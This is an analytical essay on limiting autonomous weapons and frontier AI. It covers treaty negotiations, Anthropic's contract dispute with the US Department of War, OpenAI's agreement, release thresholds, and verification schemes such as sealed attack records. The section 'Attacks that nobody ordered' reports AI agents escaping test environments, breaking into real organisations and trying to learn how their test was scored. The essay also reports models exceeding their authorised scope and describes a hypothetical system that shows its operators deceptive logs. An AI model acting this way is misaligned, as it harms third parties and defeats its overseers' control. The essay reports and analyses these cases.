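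Turkey's delegate said that nothing in the report should require states to share "proprietary technologies, source code or training data sets". An inspector would need those materials to learn what a drone could attack, so Turkey was ruling out mandatory inspections of this kind in advance, choosing security over transparency. Other governments may have agreed but seen no need to say so.

The laser protocol has no inspectors either, but a blinded soldier is at least some evidence of a violation, whereas a soldier killed by a drone doesn't show that the drone was acting autonomously. Stronger oversight within the convention is unlikely, because its members struggle to examine even the rules they already have. Procedural disputes kept the November conference from reviewing how states were carrying out the existing protocols, which Nakamitsu regretted in remarks carried by Africanews' *Nations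 agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026).

### Doing without consensus

Supporters of a limit can try to attract the major powers with a softer text, or agree on a stricter one without them. The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) take the softer approach, asking governments to endorse non-binding statements. China endorsed the first statement, in The Hague in 2023, but not the second, in Seoul in 2024. At the third summit, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of 85 participating countries signed, and Hiebert lists China, Israel, Russia and the United States among those that refused. Softer wording evidently does not guarantee wider support, though a country can also decline a harmless statement because it dislikes the forum or its hosts.

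The stricter option has worked before. In 1996 members of the Geneva convention tightened their rules on mines but could not agree to ban anti-personnel mines. Canada invited willing governments to write a separate treaty, and 122 of them signed it in December 1997. Norway did the same for cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area, and a treaty followed in 2008. About 160 states now belong to the mine treaty and about 110 to the one on cluster munitions, but the United States, Russia and China have joined neither.

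Anews reported in 2021 that diplomats warned a similar treaty on autonomous weapons would be of little use if the countries developing them stayed out. Singapore made the same point in September, and South Africa, which wants a negotiating mandate, also cautioned against leaving the convention. The mine treaty partly answers the concern about countries staying out, because the stigma against mines also influenced some armies that the treaty did not bind. Dozens of countries stopped producing anti-personnel mines, members destroyed more than 55 million of them, and the United States, which had not signed, barely used them for over two decades after 1997.

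It did not stop Russia from laying mines across Ukraine on a huge scale. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, all of which border Russia or its ally Belarus, gave notice that they were leaving the mine treaty. Ukraine declared that it was suspending its obligations, which other members disputed because the treaty does not let a country leave during a war. In March 2025 Lithuania also became the first country to leave the cluster munitions treaty.

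Five of more than 160 members have left, and no general exodus has followed, but most of the remaining members face no likely invasion and so give up little by keeping the rule. The countries that left expected to need the weapon against a neighbour that had never accepted the limit. A treaty on autonomous weapons without Russia would put them in the same position, and several of them are now buying drones in large numbers.

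States could also leave a treaty on autonomous weapons more easily than the mine ban. Finland had destroyed about a million mines to comply with the ban, so it needed new ones before its withdrawal had any military effect. An army whose drones already recognise vehicles and people might need only a software update, which it could prepare before its notice period ended.

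## Limits that AI developers set for themselves, on military use and on release

A company that refuses to sell its AI for some purpose has no assurance that its competitors will also refuse, whereas a government that gives up a weapon by treaty can expect the other members to give it up too. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, kept two limits on military use in February 2026 and lost its contracts with the US military. Developers have also set conditions for releasing their own models, chiefly those that can break into computer networks, but their rivals remain free to release similar models.

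### The two uses Anthropic refused

US intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had special versions of it. Many details of the dispute became public in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's terms of use let the department analyse foreign intelligence with Claude and even run offensive cyber operations, but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

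In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of them but kept these two. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered his officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

Amodei (2026), the company's chief executive, explained its reasons in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. He defined fully autonomous weapons as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely and automate selecting and engaging targets", which is close to the definition the Geneva experts were drafting. He supported partly autonomous weapons like those in Ukraine, and thought that even fully autonomous ones might one day be critical to national defence. He objected to using fully autonomous weapons now because current models were too unreliable and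 the necessary safeguards did not exist. On surveillance, he pointed out that the government can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life.

The limit on weapons is fairly clear. It allows the first mode of the two-mode drone and forbids the second, but it leaves open the case of an operator who has two seconds to object. The limit on surveillance is vaguer because "mass" has no set number, so files on five hundred people might or might not count.

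The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Dorf on Law's *Thanks to Anthropic for Exposing the Trump/Hegseth Plans for Mass Surveillance* (2026) raises the question of why either side would fight over these uses. If mass surveillance is unlawful, and autonomous weapons would at present probably break international law by doing too little to spare civilians, then "any lawful purpose" arguably excludes both already.

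Part of the answer is Amodei's point about purchased data, since a practice can be lawful and still be what most people would call mass surveillance. The larger part is that under "all lawful uses", the department's own lawyers would judge each case, whereas a named exception would give the company grounds to object. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Emil Michael, one of his under secretaries, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception.

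If that is what they proposed, a commander had reason to dislike it. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, Thayer (2026) argues more generally in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may decline the government's business, but the military cannot base its plans on a supplier that keeps control over lawful uses of a tool it depends on. Anthropic answered that the department could choose another supplier, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help with the switch.

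### The break and the two court cases

On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept "all lawful uses" and said he would otherwise declare the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused on the 26th. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave the military six months to switch. Hegseth then announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with the company. Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) said that neither the department nor the White House had contacted the company directly about where the negotiations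 stood.

Normally the side that draws a red line threatens whoever might cross it, but here the customer made the threats, because Anthropic could only withhold a product that other companies also sold. Hegseth had told the company that he had many other vendors.

The formal letter arrived on 4 March. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, said it covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of the department's contracts, which was much less than Hegseth had announced. Michael had just described Anthropic as an unacceptable security threat in a memorandum, but on the morning the letter arrived he emailed Amodei about new contract language, writing, "I think we are very close here."

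The department had relied on two laws, so Anthropic challenged it in two courts. On 27 August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for criticising it. The first law concerns sabotage by an adversary, and the judge found no evidence of such sabotage. She added that the department was free to choose another supplier.

On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the second law. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, this law covers manipulation of a system by "any person", and the majority read it as not requiring hostile intent. The majority concluded that Anthropic was designated because it refused a contract term, and that its public criticism played no part. The dissenting judge thought that this law, too, required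 malice, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

The majority relied partly on Claude's earlier refusals in accepting the department's fear that the model might refuse to cooperate during an operation and cause deaths. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) objects that Anthropic had since resolved those problems, and that the government had abandoned its claim that the company could manipulate Claude after delivery.

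Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal question of broad significance, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Such requests seldom succeed, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects this one to succeed because the full court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

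In the meantime, the California injunction blocks the wider ban, but the department can still exclude Claude from its own contracts. The department was about to finish moving its classified work to other models, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026).

The appeals ruling makes it riskier for a developer to limit how its model is used, although neither court said that a developer must sell its model without limits. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation* points out that a supplier's restrictions can now count as a supply chain risk even if the supplier means no harm. The next company that refuses to allow a use could lose its own contract and also business with other military contractors.

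### OpenAI's agreement on the same day

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department on 27 February. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three red lines: no use of the company's technology for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. The first two are essentially the same as Anthropic's.

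However, the contract allows "all lawful purposes", and its limit on weapons is narrower than the company's summary. OpenAI's system may not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or department policy already requires human control. The Pentagon's directive on autonomy does not require a person to approve each attack, so a weapon that satisfied the directive might also satisfy the contract. OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood at signing, so the department could not loosen the limit later by changing its policy. But the clause OpenAI published gives a date only for the directive, which it cites in a sentence about testing.

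On 2 March the two sides added wording that forbids the deliberate tracking of Americans, including through purchased personal data. Amodei had pointed out a few days earlier that purchased data was a gap. The department also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a separate agreement.

OpenAI relies less on these words than on how it supplies the model. The department can reach it only through the cloud, so the model runs in a data centre and never on a drone. OpenAI runs its own filters on the model's inputs and outputs, and its employees with security clearances work alongside military users. The company says this arrangement lets it "independently verify" that nobody breaks its limits.

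Cloud-only access does rule out one important kind of weapon, a drone that relies on the model to finish its attack after jamming has cut its radio link, as happens to many drones in Ukraine. Such a drone would also have lost its connection to the data centre. But a model in a data centre could still choose the targets beforehand. Suppose it examines aerial photographs, ranks two hundred vehicles and produces a list of coordinates, and a simple autopilot flies a drone to each one. A person has selected the targets if an officer studies the list first, but not if another program forwards it straight to the drones. OpenAI's filters would process the same request and answer in both cases, so only someone who knew how the list was used could tell them apart.

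Amodei told his staff that OpenAI's safety layer was "safety theater", according to a leaked memo described in the California ruling. He had just lost the customer to OpenAI, so he was not impartial.

### What a supplier can see

| | Anthropic's arrangement | OpenAI's arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Where the model runs | On systems that the department or its contractors control | In the cloud |
| What the supplier sees | None of the department's prompts | Requests that its filters check, plus whatever its cleared staff learn |
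| What the supplier can do after delivery | Nothing to the model itself | Update the filters or end the contract |

Anthropic had no way to check whether the department was following its restriction. The California ruling describes the restriction as purely contractual. The military version of Claude gave prompts a risk score, but Anthropic could not see the scores. According to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026), the company also told the appeals court that it had no "kill switch" once the department had deployed a model. If the department had used Claude to run an autonomous weapon, Anthropic would probably have had to learn about it from a contractor, a whistleblower or a newspaper.

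This lack of access helped Anthropic in California, where the government had first claimed that the company could disable Claude in the middle of a war. It is another example of the trade-off between transparency and security, because a supplier that could watch how soldiers used its model would also learn about their operations, and one that could switch the model off could sabotage them. OpenAI's arrangement gives the company more control than Anthropic had, so the department was evidently willing to tolerate some control by a supplier that had accepted "all lawful purposes".

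Rivals and the public know even less than the supplier. OpenAI published extracts from its contract, but The Intercept had to sue for the records on OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI used in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026).

A developer could also train the model itself to refuse, which would need no monitoring, but recent evidence is discouraging. On 8 October Anthropic announced rules that forbid customers from building targeting or fire-control software with Claude, or turning drones into weapons. NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing* describes a test in which the evaluation firm Vals AI gave models computer-generated battlefield images and asked them to mark military targets. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 marked at least one target in 73 percent of its responses to plain requests, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so in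 71 percent. No automatic filter intervened. Anthropic called the results "not acceptable" and said it was building more safeguards.

Opus 5.5 also marked ambulances and medical staff. Vals then used real satellite photographs of Minab in Iran, where a school stands beside a military compound, and Opus 5.5 marked the school in 69 percent of its responses. These errors support Amodei's claim that the models are too unreliable to choose targets. The model's willingness to answer is harder to judge, because it only marked photographs, and someone investigating an air strike might make the same request as someone planning one.

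### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

Limits on release differ from limits on military use because the developer controls a release and knows when it happens. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for dangerous capabilities, defines two levels for models able to attack networks. The table uses the April 2025 version.

| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | Automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate finding and exploiting useful flaws | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
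| What OpenAI must do | Have adequate safeguards before release | Also have safeguards during development, and halt development until it has specified them |
| First model at this level | GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 |

OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, as High when it launched on 5 February 2026, which the model's system card describes as a precaution. On 7 August, the company said it could not rule out that the unreleased Astra had reached Critical, and it paused any internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls, Reuters reported. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September, the company also suspended part of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. OpenAI confirmed on 1 September that Astra was Critical and began releasing it two days later.

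OpenAI first released the model to a limited set of organisations, with paying ChatGPT users due to follow within days. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and only a small group of testers got the full capability. OpenAI plans to widen that access through a programme called Daybreak. OpenAI therefore still released a model that had reached the Critical level, but it limited who could use which parts of the model and handled it more carefully.

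That is consistent with the written policy, which never made Critical a permanent stop. There is also a reasonable argument that defenders should have such tools first if attackers will soon have them anyway. But the protection then depends on filters that somebody might defeat and on keeping the unfiltered model from thieves. The Next Web reported in September that when the UK's AI Security Institute tested an early Astra with the filters off, the model attacked targets outside its assigned task in 29.2 percent of simulated runs. The comparable figure for an earlier OpenAI model was 6.3 percent.

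OpenAI also decides for itself whether a model has reached a level and whether the safeguards are good enough. The levels do not draw as clear a line as "no gas" did, because two engineers could disagree about what makes a target "reasonably" well defended. As a rule on first deployment, they commit OpenAI only to taking more care.

### A promise to pause that depends on competitors

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023 made a firmer commitment, to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. Later versions let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a danger threshold without comparable safeguards. The rewrite that took effect on 24 February 2026, the day of Amodei's meeting with Hegseth, weakened the commitment much further. Anthropic would now delay development over a serious risk only if it also had a significant lead over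 its competitors, Semafor reported that month.

The company argues that a responsible developer that stops alone lets the least careful developers set the pace and loses the chance to do safety research on the most advanced models. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that stopping would not help anyone if competitors were racing ahead.

An example with invented numbers shows when this argument works. Suppose that Anthropic pauses for six months, and that each of three rivals independently has a 50 percent chance of releasing an equally dangerous model in that time. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.5³, or about 88 percent, so the pause prevents an early release only about one time in eight. If Anthropic is instead a year ahead of every rival, the same pause delays the danger by the full six months. A company can therefore have a good reason to make a pause conditional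 on its lead.

If Anthropic's example lowers each rival's chance of releasing from 50 to 30 percent, the chance that at least one releases falls to about 66 percent, and the pause works about one time in three. The calculation assumes that a second dangerous model does no extra harm, which understates the harm of releasing one.

Critics object to the change for other reasons. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, headlined its report *The end of voluntary pauses*. Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, told TIME that without fixed thresholds the danger might rise gradually with no single moment to set off an alarm, which is the salami problem applied to a company's own limits. Also, in a close race no developer has a significant lead, so none of them meets the condition for pausing just when the pressure to cut corners is greatest.

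The promise not to use gas first was also conditional, but both armies could observe the event it depended on. Outsiders cannot easily tell how far ahead Anthropic believes it is, so a rival that wanted to pause in return would not know whether Anthropic's promise was in force.

The new policy does require Anthropic to publish regular reports on risk and a plan for reducing it, which gives outsiders more to criticise. The company has also paused some work without waiting for others. In August 2026 it said that, after its models had broken into other organisations' computers, it had halted outside cyber evaluations and suspended the riskier parts of its training for several weeks.

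### Attacks that nobody ordered

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed a cyberattack that had lasted from 11 to 13 July. On 20 July OpenAI discovered that the attackers were probably its own AI agents, which it had been testing on cyber tasks in what should have been an isolated environment. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. It judged that their main aim was to find out how the test was scored.

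Ten days later Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. It reported a fourth incident in September. Later that month OpenAI paused most work in which its most capable models could use tools. The Associated Press linked the decision to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. The Press Trust of India, citing OpenAI's report, traced it to an agent that had got round an internet restriction on 20 September.

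A rule on first use assumes that someone decides to use the capability. Nobody at OpenAI decided to attack Hugging Face, and for a week after the attack ended, nobody there seems to have known that the company's agents had done it. If the agents had belonged to a Chinese laboratory and the victim had been an American power company, American investigators might have traced the attack correctly, and the Chinese government might have sincerely denied it. The UN norm on critical infrastructure would have helped little, because it covers only intentional damage.

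The threat of retaliation works by changing what a decision-maker chooses, so it cannot prevent an attack that an AI agent launches without any person choosing it, although it might make the agent's owner more careful. Governments could treat any such attack as a use of the weapon, whatever the owner intended. This rule would be simple but could start a conflict over a laboratory accident. Or they could accept explanations, as British and German officers did after the gas accidents of the Second World War. Those officers could see a wrecked ship or a damaged store, whereas an accidental cyberattack looks the same from outside as a deliberate one. A government that wanted an excuse could therefore claim that its agents had escaped. It might be better to prevent such accidents by forbidding tests of these agents on systems that can reach the open internet.

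The incidents seem to have restrained OpenAI more than its thresholds did. OpenAI put Astra on sale two days after declaring it Critical. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI shelved the October release of Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI shelved it without any promise that its rivals would wait.

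### A call for red lines that did not draw them

The Global Call for AI Red Lines urged governments to go beyond what companies could do alone and agree, by the end of 2026, on international red lines for AI with strong means of enforcement. Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel peace laureate, announced it at the UN in New York on 22 September 2025. More than 200 prominent people signed, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and some employees of the leading developers.

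The call did not specify where the lines should be. Its organisers gave examples separately, including AI control of nuclear weapons, autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, and the uncontrolled release of cyber agents able to disrupt critical infrastructure. Leaving these out of the text made it easier to sign, and the organisers could fairly say that governments have to settle the details. The objection is that the details were the whole difficulty, because almost everyone can support a red line before learning which of their own activities it forbids. In Schelling's terms, the call gave governments a date but no focal point for agreeing on where the lines should be.

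One of its examples, autonomous weapons, has already missed the date, since the Geneva talks will now run until 2028.

### Proposals to slow down together

After the summer's incidents, some developers began asking for limits that would also apply to their rivals. On 9 September OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules. Three days later Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the industry's pace, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the first of these whatever others did. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match that commitment, and Elon Musk, who owns the developer xAI, wrote that "Dario is right".

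A company can take only the first step on its own. An agreement to slow down has the same weakness as the conditional pause, because each company needs to know that the others really are slowing down. Evaluators inside every company could supply that information, so the first step has to come before the second. Such an agreement might also need the government's permission, since American law restricts deals between competitors to hold back products. Mark Zuckerberg, however, suggested that companies could manage without an industry-wide slowdown, citing Meta's own decision to delay a model.

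President Trump did not want to impose a limit. On 29 September he and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, under which each company is to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a responsible board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. According to press accounts, it concerns how a company supervises itself. A company could apparently comply fully with it and still be the first to release a model more dangerous than Astra.

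OpenAI's national security principles of July 2026 repeat the ban on directing autonomous weapons, and the company continues to ask for laws on the riskiest military uses of AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It has not yet published a list of those uses. On 16 November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over its testing practices, and the company called the suit unfair.

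In early October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force". The accord has no legal force, so it gives him no power to stop a release.

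## Checking whether a weapon acted on its own: records, inspections and their limits

The text that governments agreed on in Geneva in September 2026 gives outsiders no way to check whether a person or a program chose a weapon's target. Gubrud and Altmann (2013) had already proposed one in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*. They argued that it was virtually impossible to prove that a drone's software lacked an autonomous mode, and that armies would find the attempt far too intrusive, so they suggested checking whether a person had ordered each attack. An army would then have to produce evidence that the order was given, which is easier than proving that a capability does not exist.

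### A sealed record of every attack

Suppose an operator sees a truck on her screen, marks it and orders a drone to fire a missile at it. Under the proposal, her console saves a record of the moments up to and including those orders. It contains the video and other data she saw, the commands she gave, film of her hands on the controls, and codes identifying her and her commander. The codes could be on physical keys, without which the weapon would not fire. Her army keeps the record and shows it to nobody.

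A device attached to the console then computes a hash of the record. A hash is a short code calculated from a file of any length. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing a single bit gives a different one, and nobody can reconstruct the file from its hash. The device stores the hash with the exact time of the order. Gubrud and Altmann call the device a "glass box", as opposed to a black box, because its hardware and software would be public.

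A second glass box on the drone detects the launch and stores its time and a hash of the drone's own data. Immediately afterwards, the console sends its code to the drone by radio, and the drone's box stores that too. An order given before the launch could have caused it. If the drone's box contains the console's code, the console and the drone were in contact at the time.

Inspectors from an international body regularly collect the codes and check that the boxes are working. If another government later questions the attack on the truck, the body asks the army for the record and recomputes its hash. A match with the collected code shows that nobody has altered the record since the attack. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, would let the army wait to hand over the record until it no longer affected the fighting, which might take months but probably not much more than a year. The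 body could check randomly chosen attacks as well as suspicious ones. He expects the extra cost to be negligible because armed forces already record their remote-controlled attacks.

The record could also help investigators assess cases where an operator had only two seconds to object. It would show what was on her screen and for how long. If the treaty set a minimum time for review, investigators could then tell a considered decision from a reflex.

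### What the seal cannot prove

A matching hash does not show that the record was true when the console made it. An army could film a soldier with her hands on the controls while a program chose the target and sent the order through her console. The glass box would still seal the false record. Gubrud and Altmann admit that it is difficult to prove a command came from a particular person, and claim only that their evidence would be difficult to forge.

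AI could make records easier to forge. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, imagine a nuclear command system that shows its operators logs of every required check, including an ally's confirmation, but makes its recommendation without using that confirmation. The logs would deceive even the system's owner, so an honest government could hand over a false record.

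An army might also withhold a record, or say that shelling had destroyed it. The international body would still hold the hash, which proves that the record existed but not what was in it. A treaty could count every missing record as a breach, though this would punish an army whose command post really had been shelled. The body would have no hash for an unregistered weapon. Baker notes that nuclear inspectors had a similar problem with undeclared sites.

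The scheme works least well for small drones that explode on impact, because the explosion destroys their glass-box recorders. Altmann proposes that such a drone send its data to the control station just before it attacks, but in Ukraine jamming often cuts the link at that moment. If software then finishes the attack, the console has a record that the operator marked a tank, but nothing shows whether the drone hit that tank or the one beside it. Drones that trail an optical fibre would be much easier to check, since their link normally lasts until impact.

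*Law at the Speed of AI* (November 2026) proposes that a device that loses contact keep its own records and return them when it reconnects. For some kinds of attack, the proposal would also require separate approval from each of several officers' systems before the weapon could use force. But a drone that has blown up cannot return its records, and the proposal leaves lethal autonomous weapons for a later paper.

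Even the codes could reveal useful intelligence, because each has a time attached. Gubrud and Altmann expect a thief who stole them to find "only strings of gibberish", which is true of the hashes themselves. But anyone who knew which console had produced which codes could see when each unit was busy and how often it attacked. Daley makes a similar point about AI laboratories, where a series of summary reports might reveal the pace of experiments.

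In 2024 Altmann still listed building and testing the boxes, and a systematic study of how to cheat them, as work to be done.

### Why inspecting the software in advance is not enough

An inspector can usually count or measure what a missile treaty forbids. For example, the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, which according to Fujimoto and Benz looked identical from outside. Inspectors could distinguish them by measuring neutrons from the warheads, since the SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 carried one. To cheat on a large scale, the Soviet Union would have had to build and hide missiles.

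The drone with two modes has no equivalent of those neutrons. Kallenborn (2025) points out in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* that its autonomy might be "just a setting", which a soldier could change as soon as the inspector left. An army that had deleted the second mode to pass the inspection could reload it within minutes from a copy kept elsewhere. Scharre and Lamberth add that an army can update many weapons quickly, far more easily than it can build more missiles. They think inspections will remain a weak solution unless someone solves this problem.

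One proposal is to monitor the software continuously for changes. An inspector might, for instance, record the hash of a drone's approved software, then return unannounced to check that it still matches. But an army at war has to change its software often to cope with new jamming, and someone would have to approve each version. The Pentagon's directive on autonomy already calls for a review after substantial changes. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, observe that the directive does not define "substantial".

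Even on the day of the inspection, the software might be hard to judge. A program that recognises vehicles is usually a neural network, a large set of numbers adjusted during training that nobody can read like a list of instructions. Fujimoto and Benz say that methods for interpreting such networks do not yet produce evidence that experts would generally accept as conclusive. The part of the software that requests the operator's approval would probably be ordinary code outside the network. That code is easier to read, but Gubrud (2014) warns in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* that a government could deliberately obscure it.

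Showing the software could also help a rival build decoys, so the drone's owner has good reason to refuse. Harack (2026) is more hopeful in *AI Verification* that new tools could confirm compliance without exposing secrets. An inspector might run the software on a sealed computer that reported only whether the software ever attacked without approval. That could keep the software secret, but it would not show that the drones at the front carried the same software.

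States could also build the rule into the drone's hardware. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that secure chips might let states prove to each other that their drones require a human in the loop. A chip is harder to alter than a program, but an inspector would still have to make sure that no other circuit could fire the weapon.

### Limits that do not depend on software

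Governments have sometimes limited a weapon's visible features because they could not check the feature that worried them. Several Cold War treaties restricted whole classes of missile, whatever warhead they carried. Scharre and Lamberth suggest that governments worried about drone swarms hunting people could ban all small armed drones, with or without AI. Altmann thinks a ban on all armed uncrewed vehicles could be verified best, since inspectors could look for bomb bays and weapon mounts.

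Kallenborn adds that it is too late, because around 40 countries already had armed drones in 2024. He says Ukraine and Russia had each fielded more than a million drones by March 2025. Neither country is likely to give up the piloted drones it depends on to stop the other from letting some of its own choose targets.

A rule could also restrict where autonomous weapons may operate and what they may attack. Such limits would fit the "two-tiered" approach, which would ban some types and uses of autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. SIPRI (2024) reported growing support for this approach among states. A ban on autonomous attacks in towns would be simple, and everyone could see that a drone had hit a town. But the attacking army could claim that a pilot had flown the drone, and investigators would again have to find out who chose the target. They could avoid that question only if the ban covered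 piloted drones too.

Such rules may work better at sea. Scharre and Lamberth suggest agreeing on how crewless ships should behave near other vessels. A nearby captain could see whether a crewless ship had kept its distance, whatever software was steering it. A navy could still change the ship's behaviour with a software update, but other crews would see it break the rule.

### Signs of autonomy on the battlefield

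Kallenborn wants investigators to study how weapons behave in combat, because making a simple autonomous weapon takes only basic programming skills. Hobbyists have built paintball guns that find and shoot targets by themselves. Kallenborn and Altmann suggest most of the signs of autonomy listed below. Attacks under jamming, which the war in Ukraine has made common, are another possible sign.

| What an observer finds | Why it suggests autonomy | What else could explain it |
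|---|---|---|
| A weapon fires a fraction of a second after a target appears | No person could have looked and decided so quickly | A person had approved the target in advance |
| Hundreds of drones attack together | The army is unlikely to have a pilot for each one | The drones followed programmed routes |
| A swarm splits into many groups that react separately | Controlling them would take too many operators | People had assigned each group its targets beforehand |
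| A drone hits a moving vehicle under heavy jamming | No radio order could have reached it | The operator marked the vehicle before the link failed, or used an optical fibre |
| A captured drone has no receiver | Nobody could have sent it orders after launch | It was flying to fixed coordinates |

An army could also disguise some of these signs, for example by programming its drones to wait three seconds before firing so that they seemed no faster than a human operator. The delay would sacrifice much of the speed that makes autonomy attractive, so the test would still be of some use even if it detected no violations.

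Captured drones provide more direct evidence, and both sides in Ukraine lose so many that investigators have plenty to examine. Kallenborn lists flight logs, images and components as useful evidence, and considers the absence of a specialised AI chip strong evidence that a drone was not autonomous. That may be true of a drone that recognises vehicles by camera, but the Harpy, which dates from the 1980s, finds radars without modern AI.

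A military drone may encrypt or destroy its memory. Drones recovered intact are mostly those that failed to attack, while the logs that matter most, from drones that did attack, have usually been blown up. The side holding a captured drone is often also the one making the accusation, which gives it a reason to alter the evidence.

People inside the army may know more than any outside observer. Gubrud and Altmann wanted national laws to oblige soldiers and citizens to report violations. They also expected powerful autonomous weapons to need extensive testing, which would be difficult to hide. That is reasonable for a new combat aircraft, but a drone unit could switch off the request for approval with only a few people knowing. Whistle-blowers are also more likely to come forward where courts and newspapers can protect them, so this check would reveal much more about some governments than others.

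### When most accusations are wrong

Some invented numbers illustrate how often a good test could lead to false accusations. Suppose an army carries out 10,000 drone strikes and breaks the rule in 1 percent of them by letting software choose the target. Its enemy has a test that catches 90 percent of the breaches and wrongly flags 2 percent of the other strikes.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
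|---|---|---|---|
| Software chose the target | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| A person chose the target | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 288 | 9,712 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 288 accusations, about 31 percent, are correct. Lawful strikes outnumber breaches by 99 to one, so a small error rate produces more false accusations than there are breaches. Accusations are less reliable the more rarely the army breaks the rule. If it broke the rule in 10 percent of its strikes, the same test would produce 900 correct accusations and 180 false ones, so five in six would be correct.

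These false alarms are a serious problem for a rule enforced by retaliation. If the enemy answered every alarm by releasing its own autonomous drones, it would do so 198 times in response to strikes that a person had ordered. The accused army would know it had kept the rule each time, would see the response as an unprovoked breach, and might retaliate in turn. But if the enemy ignored the alarms, the army could break the rule unpunished.

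One remedy is to require a second test. If it were equally accurate and made its mistakes independently, it would confirm 81 of the 90 correct accusations and only about four of the 198 false ones. About 95 percent of the remaining accusations would be correct, but missed breaches would rise from 10 to 19. In practice the two tests might make the same mistakes, because both could flag a lawful strike that software completed during jamming.

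Sealed records would be a better second test, because the accused army could use them to defend itself. But under Altmann's scheme the army might not have to produce them for months, and a government considering retaliation would probably have to decide much sooner. The scheme is therefore better suited to penalties that can wait, such as the economic and diplomatic sanctions Kallenborn has in mind. An army could still release a record early to prevent a reprisal, if it was willing to show what its operator had seen.

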